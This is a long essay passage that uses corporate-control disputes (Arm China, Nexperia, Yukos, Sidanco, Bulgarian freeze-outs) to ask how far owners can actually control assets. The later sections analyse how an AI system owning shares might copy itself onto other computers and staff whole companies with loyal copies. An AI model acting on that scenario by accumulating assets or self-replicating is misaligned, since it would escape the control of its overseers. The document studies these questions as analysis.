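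Suppose a clerk at Arm China's bank receives two letters. In one, the directors write that they have dismissed Wu and that the bank should ignore his instructions. In the other, which carries the company's seal, Wu gives the bank orders as usual. The clerk can't judge whether the board meeting was valid, but the government's register lists Wu and the seal is genuine, so the safe choice is to follow Wu's orders. Customers, landlords and newly hired engineers are in the same position.

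The seal belonged to Arm China, so Wu had no right to keep it if his dismissal was valid. But proving the dismissal valid could take years in court. Registering a new representative was also hard, because officials usually wanted an application bearing the seal or the old representative's signature. Since July 2024, China's revised Company Law has let the new representative sign the application, which removes part of this problem.

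### How Arm's owners got rid of Wu

Arm and Hopu together held about 83% of the shares and both wanted Wu out, but the dispute still lasted 22 months. On 28 April 2022 the Shenzhen authorities registered Liu Renchen as the new legal representative. They also gave Liu a new seal and business licence, according to an Arm spokesperson quoted in Goh and Lee (2022). Wu could then do little with the old seal.

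Arm (2022) announced, jointly with Hopu and SoftBank, that Arm China's board had unanimously appointed Liu and Eric Chen, a SoftBank executive, as co-chief executives. Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* reported Wu's reply that no such board meeting had taken place. Someone at Arm China used its official WeChat account to post a letter supporting Wu, supposedly signed by more than 430 staff.

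It isn't clear why the authorities acted when they did. Liu was a deputy dean at a research institute of Tsinghua, a state university, and sat on a political advisory committee in Shenzhen. Che wrote that the dispute had ended "with the apparent help of the Chinese government". eeNews Analog's *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO* reported another possible cause, that Arm had begun to transfer its own stake in Arm China.

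Arm completed that transfer by moving its 48% to Acetone, a company that SoftBank controlled, and kept only 10% of Acetone. That left Arm with a 4.8% interest in Arm China (10% of 48%). The transfer meant Arm no longer had to include Arm China in its accounts, which made it easier for Arm to list on the stock market.

The owners removed the manager, but Arm did not regain control of the business. Arm's 2023 prospectus described Arm China as its largest customer and as independent of Arm, according to Toh's *China is huge for chip designer Arm*. About a quarter of Arm's sales came from China. The Star's *Arm's China relationship complicates IPO* (2023) found it still unclear which shareholders controlled Arm China, and some of Wu's lawsuits were continuing. Those shareholders included investors with ties to Wu, according to a news article reposted on SemiWiki.

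### Nexperia loses its owner and its factory

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, in enormous numbers, many of them for cars. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech owned all of it, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, ran Nexperia as its chief executive.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to stop Nexperia from moving assets or changing its management without permission. The government feared that production and knowledge would leave Europe. The next day the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with disputes inside companies, suspended the founder as chief executive. Other Nexperia executives had requested the suspension, accusing him of making Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from a Shanghai factory in which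 he had an interest. If true, that would be a form of tunnelling, which means moving value out of a company to those who control it. Wingtech denied wrongdoing.

The court then put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator's management and appointed an outside director with a deciding vote. Wingtech still owned Nexperia and kept the cash-flow rights, including a claim on any dividends, but it lost the control rights because the administrator now voted its shares.

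But the court had no power in China. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe and had been sending many of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts them up and packages the chips. The plant handled about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. In early October China banned exports from the plant. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Later that month headquarters stopped sending wafers to the plant, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. China then let some exports resume, and in November the minister suspended the Dutch government's order, but the court's measures stayed in force.

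Wingtech owned 100% of Nexperia but could no longer direct it, and Nexperia could no longer direct its main Chinese subsidiary, which it also wholly owned.

### The two halves go to court

The Chinese unit spent the next year replacing its supplies from Europe. By August 2026, less than 11 months after those supplies stopped, it was making chips on 12-inch wafers. Its head presented this as a comeback from a Dutch cutoff, according to Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

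Headquarters saw it as a rival business built with Nexperia's own assets. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, its founder and two of Nexperia's own Chinese companies for $2 billion (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejected the claim and accused the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*).

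Wingtech had already sued Nexperia and others in China. It wants 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) from them for carrying out what it calls "discriminatory restrictive measures" (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. It also froze Nexperia's shares in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*). Nexperia said that this would not affect its daily operations, which is plausible because it had already lost control of those subsidiaries.

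On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber imposed new restrictions on Wingtech and told it to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The threat of penalties gives the court some influence over what Wingtech does in China, but probably only to the extent that Wingtech has assets a Dutch court can reach, and the main one is Nexperia.

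The sides had not settled by early December. Stefan Tilger, Nexperia's interim chief executive, thinks the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). The court-appointed officials are asking investors whether they would buy a stake, perhaps a majority. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed a split, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

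### Why a majority of the shares didn't settle it

A shareholder's vote affects a factory only through other people. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint a manager. Officials record the appointment, and then banks, customers and staff act on the record. Any of them can refuse to do their part, which is easy to forget because a company can go for decades without it happening.

At Alibaba, the owners' control failed at the board, where shareholders with more than two-thirds of the shares had only half the seats. Even a full board couldn't have ordered Ma's separate company to return Alipay, or the central bank to license it. At Arm China, the directors voted by a large majority to remove Wu, but the official record still named him for 22 months. At Nexperia, a court took away the owner's votes, and then the staff in Dongguan stopped obeying the people who were using those votes. An AI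 system that owned shares would depend on all these people, and also on whoever ran its computers.

| Lever | Who held it | What it gave them | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment licence | Ma's company | The legal right to run Alipay | Alipay needed Taobao's business |
| Seal and registration | Allen Wu | The power to sign for Arm China | Officials could register someone else and issue a new seal |
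| Court order | Nexperia's court-appointed managers | The votes on Wingtech's shares | Nobody enforced it in China |
| Factory and staff | Nexperia's Chinese unit | About 70% of shipments | The factory needed wafers |

The seal and the licence gave their holders power only because an authority recognised them, and that authority could void them in a day. Shenzhen could issue a new seal, but a trained workforce and a factory are much harder to replace. Whoever controls them also has leverage without needing a legal right to it, which is why Nexperia's Chinese unit could hold out against a foreign court that had the formal power to replace its managers.

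### What the owners had to bargain with

Owners who couldn't give orders could still withhold things the business needed. Alipay needed Taobao's customers and Alibaba's technology. Ma and Tsai also owned Alibaba shares, and a long fight with Yahoo and SoftBank would have made those shares harder to sell. This probably explains why they agreed to return so much of the value, even though they already had Alipay and its licence.

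Arm could do something similar, because Arm China had little to sell without Arm's designs. But Arm could license designs to Chinese customers only through Arm China, so cutting it off would have cost Arm up to a quarter of its sales, which made the threat hard to use.

Nexperia's headquarters carried out its threat and stopped sending wafers to the Chinese unit. That hurt the unit at first, but also gave it a strong reason to find other suppliers. Suppose that going without wafers costs a factory 10 a month, and that arranging another supply takes 11 months and costs 50. The factory loses at most 160, and after that the threat permanently stops working. If arranging another supply took only two months, the factory would lose at most 70. So if AI systems could rebuild a supply chain much faster than people can, an owner who relied on withholding supplies would have much less bargaining power.

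### Close attention didn't save Wingtech

Yahoo gave Alipay very little attention. It had one seat on the parent company's board, and by its own account it learned of the August 2010 transfer seven months after it happened. If Yahoo had watched more closely, it might have got a fair price or a Chinese buyer other than Ma. Arm China's directors were more alert. They investigated Wu and voted to remove him, but knowing about the problem didn't get them the seal.

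Wingtech was closely involved in Nexperia, because Wingtech's founder was running it, and the Dutch executives and the government objected to his role. A Chinese shareholder that collected its dividends and left a Dutch chief executive alone might well have kept its votes. American index funds face a much milder penalty for getting involved, since they can use the simple disclosure form only while they don't try to influence control. An owner can protect itself from a bad manager by taking active control, but doing so can also give a government a reason to step in.

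After losing control, the owners had very little power over what the businesses did. Alibaba was entitled to payment services from Alipay, at fees that Alibaba's outside directors approved. Arm could deal with Arm China as a supplier deals with a customer. Nexperia could not even get its Chinese subsidiaries to send their financial figures, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

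The financial losses were large and sudden, unlike the steady percentages that fund managers and hotel companies charge. Nexperia's 2025 accounts included $1.18 billion of one-off losses after it lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). That was equal to 58% of its revenue for the year. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, did worse. Wingtech had agreed to sell its phone-assembly business before the dispute began, so Nexperia was most of what it had left. By mid-November Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

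Managers took control of Alipay and Arm China, while a court took control of one half of Nexperia and a subsidiary's staff took control of the other. In all three disputes, a government had a large say in how long the new controllers could stay in charge. China's central bank gave Ma's company its licence, and officials in Shenzhen eventually stopped recognising Wu. Nexperia's two halves are under different governments, and neither government can enforce its decisions on the other's half.

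## Russian minority shareholders in the 1990s: ownership without courts to protect it

Most people who owned Russian shares in the 1990s had nothing to bargain with, unlike Yahoo and Arm when each lost control of one business. These shareholders were minority shareholders, meaning someone else had enough votes to control the company, and they could rarely get a court to enforce the laws meant to protect them.

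### Where the passive owners came from

Between 1992 and 1994, Russia privatised about 14,000 state enterprises, largely by giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares. Many people handed their vouchers to investment funds, which spread them across companies much as an index fund does. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of these funds, which together held shares in about 5,000 companies. The funds had little influence because managers and other insiders dominated the companies.

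In 1995 the government began borrowing money against its stakes in large companies, a scheme known as "loans for shares". It never repaid the loans, so the lenders ended up with the shares. According to *Yukos Oil* (Yousef-Martinek, Minder and Rabimov, 2003), Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, Menatep, gained control of the oil company Yukos this way and had 90% of it by 1997. The price was about $400 million, which Khodorkovsky later defended by pointing out that Yukos came with $3 billion of debt.

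In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Black, Kraakman and Tarassova admit that they had supported rapid privatisation, hoping that owners who wanted profits would revive the companies. Instead, many of the people who controlled the companies made their money through self-dealing, or arranging transactions between the company and themselves. Black and his colleagues conclude that rapid mass privatisation will probably lead to huge amounts of self-dealing unless a country already has good institutions to control it.

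### Yukos and the owners of its oil fields

Yukos was a holding company, and outside investors owned part of the subsidiaries that produced the oil. One of these investors, Kenneth Dart, controlled stakes of 20% to 25% in two subsidiaries and a similar stake in a third, as The Moscow Times' *Dart, Yukos Resolve Long-Running Feud* reported.

Yukos took value from these investors mainly through transfer pricing, which means setting the price at which one part of a group sells to another. Suppose Yukos owns 75% of a subsidiary and outsiders own 25%. The subsidiary spends $6 to produce a barrel of oil that would sell for $16 on the open market. At that price it makes a $10 profit, and the outsiders' share is $2.50. But if Yukos makes the subsidiary sell it the barrel for $6, the subsidiary makes no profit. Yukos then resells the barrel for $16 and keeps the whole $10, so the outsiders get nothing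 even though they still own a quarter of the subsidiary.

Yukos's own share price also fell, from a high of $6.50 in 1997 to less than $1 after Russia's currency crisis in August 1998. Yousef-Martinek and colleagues report that the sharpest fall came when Yukos began to drain its subsidiaries, presumably because investors expected the controllers to drain Yukos next.

Another method was dilution, in which a company sells new shares cheaply to insiders. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each, and outsiders own 25 of them. The company sells 300 new shares to a friend of the controller for 1 each. The company is now worth 1,300 and has 400 shares, so each is worth 3.25. The outsiders' shares have fallen in value from 250 to about 81, and their votes from 25% of the total to about 6%.

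Yukos planned to sell newly issued shares in its subsidiaries to companies in Cyprus for less than market value. The plan required shareholders' meetings, and angry investors said Yukos had moved meetings at the last minute to places 300 miles away. Controllers of Russian companies also sometimes barred minority shareholders from voting. Dart fought Yukos in the courts and the press, while Yukos called him a vulture investor who was obstructing a sensible reorganisation. Yukos got its plans approved, and Dart sold his stakes to two Cyprus companies.

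### BP's tenth of Sidanco

BP, a much larger investor, also had trouble. In 1997 it paid $571 million for 10% of the Russian oil company Sidanco. The Independent's *Russian failure hits BP Amoco* reported that BP had wanted access to a Siberian gas field. The Russian conglomerate Interros owned 43% of Sidanco and dominated it.

In January 1999 a creditor took Sidanco to court over unpaid debts and pushed it into bankruptcy. By the spring, BP had written off $200 million of its investment, according to Jamestown Foundation's *BP's Dry Hole* (1999), or half the investment, according to CNNfn's *BP Amoco to rescue rubles* (1999). BP asked a Moscow court to let it name the bankruptcy manager, but Interros objected and the court refused.

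Sidanco's best subsidiary, Chernogorneft, was in bankruptcy too. It produced about half of Sidanco's oil, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP Amoco, TNK make peace, freeing Ex-Im loans*. Norex, which owned an oil field together with Chernogorneft, later claimed in a lawsuit that the bankruptcy was a set-up. In Norex's account, described in Fortune's *Why its Russian mess should not surprise BP* (2011), a creditor with ties to a rival, Tyumen Oil (TNK), sued Chernogorneft over an unpaid bill. Chernogorneft and BP both offered to pay it, but the creditor refused because it needed an unpaid bill to force a bankruptcy.

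In November 1999 TNK bought Chernogorneft at a bankruptcy auction for about $176 million, against the wishes of its owners. The Independent's *BP reviews investment in Russia* (1999) names the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development as one of those owners. Chernogorneft had estimated reserves of 287 million tonnes, or about 2.1 billion barrels, so TNK paid roughly 8 cents per barrel of reserves.

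BP got a better result than the courts had offered because the British and US governments intervened. Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Vladimir Putin about the case in September. In December, after BP complained to American officials, the US government blocked $498 million of loan guarantees for TNK (Oil & Gas Journal, *Tyumen to transfer key subsidiary to Sidanco*, 2000). That month, TNK agreed to return Chernogorneft's assets in exchange for just over 25% of Sidanco (Oil & Gas Journal, *TNK cites possible delay on Sidanco-Chernogorneft negotiations*, 2000).

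Carrying this out took much longer. In August 2001 BP (2001) announced a new agreement to return the assets, under which BP would keep its 10%. TNK's owners were by then buying 44% of Sidanco from Interros and its affiliates. The next year BP bought more of Sidanco for $375 million. The Moscow Times' *BP Buys Sidanco Stake for $375M* gives Sidanco's valuation in each deal, which can be used to calculate what BP's original stake was worth.

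| Deal | Value of all of Sidanco | Value of BP's original 10% |
|---|---|---|
| BP's first purchase, 1997 | $5.71 billion | $571 million |
| Agreement to return Chernogorneft, August 2001 | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| BP's second purchase, 2002 | $2.5 billion | $250 million |

BP could ask a prime minister to write a letter on its behalf, which few other minority shareholders could have done. Even with two governments helping it, BP had lost more than half its investment after five years.

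BP then went into business with the people who had taken Chernogorneft. In 2003 it put just under $8 billion into a joint venture, TNK-BP. The venture faced large back-tax claims, and its BP-appointed chief executive had to leave Russia. But according to *TNK-BP saga raises questions about BP's handling of political risk*, BP received $19 billion in dividends and then sold its half to the state oil company Rosneft in 2013 for about $26.7 billion in cash and Rosneft shares. BP wrote off those shares after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

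### Following profits through Indian family groups

Cases like these show that controllers can take a great deal, but not how often they do. In 2000 the economists Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer published an article on tunnelling, the kind of self-dealing alleged at Nexperia. Tunnelling is hard to measure because the people who do it try to hide it.

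Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, found an indirect way to measure tunneling. Many Indian families control groups of companies but own much more of some than of others. If a family owns 10% of a steelmaker and 60% of a cement company, moving 100 of profit from the steelmaker to the cement company raises the family's share of that profit from 10 to 60.

Suppose steel prices rise. The steelmaker's profits should rise about as much as those of other steelmakers its size. If they rise less, and the cement company's profits rise although nothing has changed in the cement business, the family may have moved the money. When the cement industry has a good year, profits shouldn't move to the steelmaker, because the family would lose by moving them.

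Bertrand and colleagues found this pattern in about 18,500 yearly company records from 1989 to 1999. In companies where the controlling family had low cash-flow rights, more than 25% of each extra rupee of profit seemed to disappear, mostly through one-off gains and losses and other items outside the company's ordinary business. The records didn't show each family's stake directly, so Bertrand and colleagues estimated it from the shares that directors and small investors held.

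A later study, *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010), reports instead that Indian groups do not tunnel on average after accounting for their companies' different business strategies. For example, a steelmaker that has to hire workers and build furnaces before it can expand will at first gain less from a rise in steel prices, even if nobody steals from it. This is a good objection to reading every shortfall as theft, but it explains less easily why the missing profit would turn up in another company in the same group. The 25% figure is probably best treated as a sign that tunnelling can be large, not as a typical rate.

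### A new law in Bulgaria

Bulgaria provides a more direct test of the law's effect because in 2002 it changed its rules for companies on the stock exchange but not for those that had already left. In *How Does Law Affect Finance?* (2010), Atanasov, Black and colleagues followed 822 companies that had gone through mass privatisation in 1998. By 2003, 560 of them had diluted their shareholders, left the stock exchange or done both.

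Leaving the exchange was often a way to get rid of small shareholders. In a freeze-out, the controller makes them sell, usually at a low price. In an earlier version of their study, Atanasov, Ciccotello and Gyoshev (2005) put the average offer at about a quarter of the shares' true value. But 386 companies left the exchange without making any offer. Their shareholders kept shares they could hardly sell, in companies that no longer had to send them accounts.

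At Sofarma, whose shares traded at about 13 lev in December 2000, the controlling shareholder announced a sale of new shares at 1 lev each that would multiply the number of shares by more than six. If 13 lev was a fair price, a shareholder who didn't buy any would have lost about 78% of the value of their holding. Existing shareholders could usually buy some of the cheap shares, but if they expected a freeze-out at an even lower price, buying would only have given the controller more money to take.

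The 2002 law gave every shareholder a right to buy new shares, which they could also sell to someone else. It made controllers offer to buy out small shareholders at a price that the regulator had approved, and stopped companies from leaving the exchange without an offer. Atanasov and colleagues found these changes:

- Before the law, minority shareholders bought almost none of the shares in large new issues. Afterwards, they bought roughly their full share.
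- At companies that had already left the exchange, and so were outside the law, there was no significant change.
- Prices in freeze-outs roughly quadrupled relative to the companies' sales.
- Share prices rose most, relative to assets, at the companies where dilution or a freeze-out had been most likely.

But reported profits at those riskier companies also fell, which suggests that some controllers began to divert profits when they could no longer take shares. The study gives an example with numbers it describes as realistic. Without tunnelling, a share would be worth 100. The risk of dilution and a freeze-out cuts its price to 41.5. The new law removes that risk, but the controller starts taking 25% of the profits, so the price rises only to 75. The law still helps shareholders a lot, though less than it would if controllers had no other way to take money.

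### Why small owners are rare in many countries

If controllers can take so much, small investors will pay little for shares. A founder who sells to them gets a poor price and gives up an easy chance to self-deal, so the founder has good reason to keep control. La Porta and colleagues used this argument to explain why companies in many countries have one dominant owner. Hamdani notes that their 1999 review of large companies in 27 countries found relatively few that were widely held. Owning small stakes in everything, as index funds do, may therefore depend on laws that many countries have lacked.

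The main criticism concerns these economists' method, which was to score each country's legal rules and compare the score with the size of its stock market or the spread of share ownership. A country with a large stock market may pass better laws because its many shareholders demand them, or something else, such as honest government, may produce both. The scores can also be wrong. In 2010 the legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the best-known index and had to correct the scores of 33 of 46 countries.

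Written rules can also be a poor guide to practice. Bertrand and colleagues describe India's company law as quite good on paper but hard to enforce because of corruption. Russia had a similar problem. The Bulgarian study avoids most of these difficulties by comparing companies within one country, and it supports the idea that particular rules can protect small shareholders if a regulator enforces them.

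### Yukos reforms, and then the state takes it

In 1999 a Russian brokerage called Yukos a "corporate governance nightmare" and ranked it last in its yearly survey. Within four years, Western newspapers were praising it as a leader in corporate governance. Yukos adopted American accounting standards, hired a Western auditor, appointed independent directors and began to pay dividends. It also promised that new share issues would need more than 75% of the votes. This changed little at first, because Khodorkovsky's group still held more than 75%.

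By then Yukos had bought out many of the investors it had mistreated, so the reforms mostly helped newer shareholders. They also helped Khodorkovsky, who told a reporter, "Everything we have done has been designed to increase our share price." According to Institutional Investor's *Russian evolution*, Yukos shares rose from 10 cents in mid-1999 to $9.01 a little over three years later, which made his 36.3% stake worth about $7.3 billion. At the 1999 price, the same stake would have been worth about $80 million.

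A controller who wants to sell shares or borrow against them has a reason to stop stealing. Suppose investors value a company at ten times its yearly profit, and the controller owns 36%. Stealing $1 of profit gains the controller $0.64, since the other $0.36 already belonged to the controller. But if investors then expect to lose $1 every year, the company's value falls by $10 and the controller's stake by $3.60. A controller who plans to sell soon would therefore lose money by stealing, though one who plans to stay and keep taking the profit wouldn't.

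The reforms were only one reason the share price rose. Oil went from $10 a barrel in early 1999 to $28 a year later, while Yukos cut its production cost from $9.50 to $5.50. Together, these changes raised its margin before taxes and transport from 50 cents a barrel to $22.50.

In December 2003 Russia's tax ministry began a series of new audits of Yukos. *Destruction of Yukos*, on Khodorkovsky's own website, puts the tax bill for 2000 to 2004 at more than $30 billion. That was more than the whole company was worth in 2002, which was about $20 billion judging by the value of Khodorkovsky's stake.

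The tax claims were based on how Yukos had sold its oil. The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* describes the ministry's finding that in 2000 Yukos had worked through 22 trading companies in low-tax areas. These companies were independent on paper but only traded oil from Yukos's subsidiaries. The ministry treated their profits as Yukos's own and taxed them at a higher rate. Yukos argued that the authorities had invented new legal rules for it alone.

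The state then auctioned Yukos's main oil-producing subsidiary and put the rest through bankruptcy. An American court had ordered two likely bidders to stay out of the auction, but Rosneft got around the order by using another company as the buyer, according to *Taxation and Expropriation*. The court later dismissed the case because it saw little chance of reorganising Yukos. Khodorkovsky had made Yukos safer from its own controllers but had not protected it from the state.

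### What a claim at risk is worth

A simple formula shows how much the risk of losing a claim reduces its value to the owner. Suppose a claim pays 5 at the end of every year, and the owner could earn 5% a year elsewhere. If the claim is safe, it is worth 100, because 100 invested elsewhere would also earn 5 a year.

Now suppose that each year, just after the payment, there is a 5% chance that someone takes the whole claim. Call its value today *V*. A year from now the owner will have 5, and a 95% chance of still holding a claim worth *V*. For the claim to be as good as investing the same money elsewhere, this must equal 1.05*V*:

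1.05*V* = 5 + 0.95*V*

so *V* is 50. In general, the value is the yearly payment divided by the sum of the discount rate and the yearly chance of loss.

| Yearly chance of total loss | Value of a claim paying 5 a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 83 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 50% | 9 |

Tunnelling also lowers the payment. If a controller takes a quarter of the profits, the claim with a 5% risk pays 3.75 a year and is worth 37.5. The risk reduces a claim's value most for patient owners. For an owner with a discount rate of 1%, as a very patient AI system might have, a safe claim is worth 500, but a 5% yearly risk cuts that to 83.

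Gathering more claims may still be worthwhile, because their price may fall too. An owner who pays 50 for the risky claim still expects to earn 5% a year after losses. BP's dividends from TNK-BP averaged about 24% of its investment per year. At a 5% discount rate, payments like that would make a claim worth buying even if the yearly risk of total loss were as high as 19%.

Buying more becomes pointless when a new claim costs more than it is worth. If something costs 60 to build and pays 5 a year, the owner should build it at a yearly risk of 3%, when it is worth 62.5, but not at 4%, when it is worth about 56.

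Even free claims can be worth refusing if owning more makes the owner a more tempting target. Suppose an owner's 100 claims are worth 5,000 in total when the yearly risk of losing them all is 5%. If ten more claims raise that risk to 6%, the total is still 5,000. If they raise it to 7%, the total falls to about 4,600, and the owner would be better off without the extra ten.

The risk of losing claims is sometimes a reason to acquire more of them. An owner who needs about 50 working claims in ten years, and expects to lose 5% of them each year, should start with 84. This works only if the losses are mostly independent of each other. Russia's weak courts put every holding there at risk at once, so an owner would have needed claims in other countries too.

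### Protection takes attention too

A Russian citizen with a voucher could own shares without spending any time on them, just as an index fund investor can. But an American index fund manager can spend as little as a day a year on each company partly because courts, regulators and auditors do much of the work of protecting the fund's shares. In Russia, shareholders had to do that work themselves. Dart campaigned in the courts and the press over a few companies, but nobody could have done the same for thousands. A passive owner therefore reaches the coordination limit much sooner where the law is weak.

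Even owners who paid close attention had very little influence over what a company did. Dart's campaign failed to stop the share issues, and BP got Chernogorneft back only with help from abroad. Owners could lose anything from part of the profit, as in the Indian groups, to nearly all of it, as when a parent company bought its subsidiary's oil at cost.

Shareholders also faced different threats over time. Yukos's minority shareholders first had to worry about Khodorkovsky, while Sidanco's had to worry about a rival that had a creditor on its side. By 2004, the Russian state was taking Yukos from both Khodorkovsky and the investors he had won over.

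## A company staffed by copies of one AI

In every case so far, the people who ran an asset had aims of their own. Host's hotel managers wanted fees, and Clive wanted a fortune. An AI system might not have to rely on people like that. Because it is software, it could copy itself onto other computers and put one copy in charge of each factory. Each copy would presumably want whatever the original wants.

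According to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), bureaucracy and employees' private interests use up much of what a human organisation gains by growing. The book argues that an AI system could avoid much of that loss because its parts need not have private interests. It would also have no disgruntled staff for a rival to hire or bribe. If Bostrom is right, the objection that large holdings become too hard to run would fail even if the AI managed its holdings itself instead of owning them passively.

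### What a loyal workforce would change

Much of the trouble of coordinating a large company comes from people wanting different things. Managers hide bad news, departments fight over budgets, and the company pays auditors to check on everyone. A company whose workers all shared the chief executive's aims would avoid most of these problems and keep the advantages of size, such as cheaper production.

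A company staffed by copies of one AI would also gain more from mergers. Suppose a mine can dig ore for 10 a tonne but charges 15, and the ore is worth 12 a tonne to a steelworks. The steelworks doesn't buy, so a possible gain of 2 a tonne is lost. An AI that ran both would send the ore over. Human conglomerates try to do this too, but the head of the mine may exaggerate the cost to protect a bonus. Taken to its limit, this is an argument for one AI running the whole economy.

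The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a milder version in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). In his example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies review every change to the company's code and answer every customer, and a central AI absorbs what they learn. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI, because so much depends on its decisions.

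Patel is only 25% sure that AI companies will look roughly like this, and doubts that one of them must take over everything. A company learns from its profits and losses whether its plans are any good. Without competitors, it could go wrong for a long time before it noticed.

In the simplified hierarchy from earlier, with ten subordinates per manager, profit peaked at six levels when each level passed on 90% of the intent it received. If copies passed on 99%, profit would peak at sixty-eight levels. The table compares the two cases.

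| Levels | Workers | Intent that arrives at 99% | Profit at 90% | Profit at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 94.1% | 62,882 | 882,960 |
| 7 | 10 million | 93.2% | −434,062 | 8.6 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 90.4% | −3.0 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 68 | 10^68 | 50.5% | about −10^68 | about 10^66 |

Ten levels hold more workers than there are people, and they lose about as much intent as a single level does at 90%. An AI would run out of computers, energy and useful work long before it reached the sixty-eighth level, so in practice the limit would not constrain it.

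Copies might also supervise more subordinates than a person can. If each copy supervised a thousand subordinates instead of ten, three levels would be enough for a billion workers, and 72.9% of the owner's intent would reach them even if each level still passed on only 90%.

Nobody has measured the 99%, though, and it depends on more than loyalty. A copy may share all the original's goals but lack its knowledge, or be unable to pass on everything it has seen.

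### When local knowledge can travel

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people who can't write most of it down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, examine what happens to this argument if AI can record and move that knowledge.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each manager can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Everyone then bargains over the proceeds. A manager who owns the café can threaten to carry on alone, and so gets more of the reward for that effort and has more reason to make it.

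The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the effort's value that a manager could still get without headquarters.

To divide the proceeds, the model averages what each party adds over every order in which the three could join the business. Part of a manager's reward is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest gives a weight of one-sixth to what the manager adds when working only with headquarters, and one-half to what the manager adds alone. If the effort adds 1 when the manager works with headquarters on one café, the rest of the reward is:

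- λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, since the manager alone then has nothing to work with
- 1/6 + α/2 if the manager owns the café

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. So central ownership is certainly better if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, that is, if λ > 1 + 3α. If managers could get 20% of the value on their own, this condition holds when central direction makes their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

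That calculation assumes headquarters can use what the managers know. If the knowledge stays in their heads, a café without its manager is worthless to headquarters, so owning it brings no coordination gain. Local ownership is then better, as Hayek thought. But once AI turns the knowledge into data, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, which restores the case for central ownership. Simpler software did some of this in the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to push and when to hand out free samples.

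Headquarters must also be able to process all that data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* managers and a headquarters that can process only *K* of their sites. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and 20% autonomy, a headquarters needs a coordination gain of about 12 if it can process only ten of them, but 1.2 if it can process all 100. An AI could raise *K*, a kind of coordination limit, by buying more computing power.

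The model may even understate the case for central control when the managers are loyal copies. In the model, the advantage of local ownership is that owning a café motivates its manager to work, but a copy that already shares the headquarters' aims doesn't need that motivation.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe factors that could still favour local decisions. AI systems learn less about rare situations, where a person on the spot may do better. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to decide for itself. Even contracts between machines can't cover everything, so a local AI may need the right to deal with surprises. The law can also require a human judge or pilot, or stop companies from merging and pooling their data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

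*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) predicts that companies in some industries will shrink instead, because AI also makes it cheaper to buy from outside suppliers. Linking every pair among 100 suppliers separately means maintaining 4,950 connections, but 100 are enough if they all use one shared standard. In fields such as medicine and law, where knowledge goes out of date quickly, outside specialists can also spread the cost of keeping up across many clients. The prediction holds only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it.

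Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such systems, so they have a stake in this outcome. Their argument is sound within its limits, but nobody yet knows whether AI will do more to lower the cost of using markets or the cost of coordinating work inside companies. If it does more to lower the cost of using markets, an AI could achieve many of its goals without owning the assets or copying itself.

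### The dilemma

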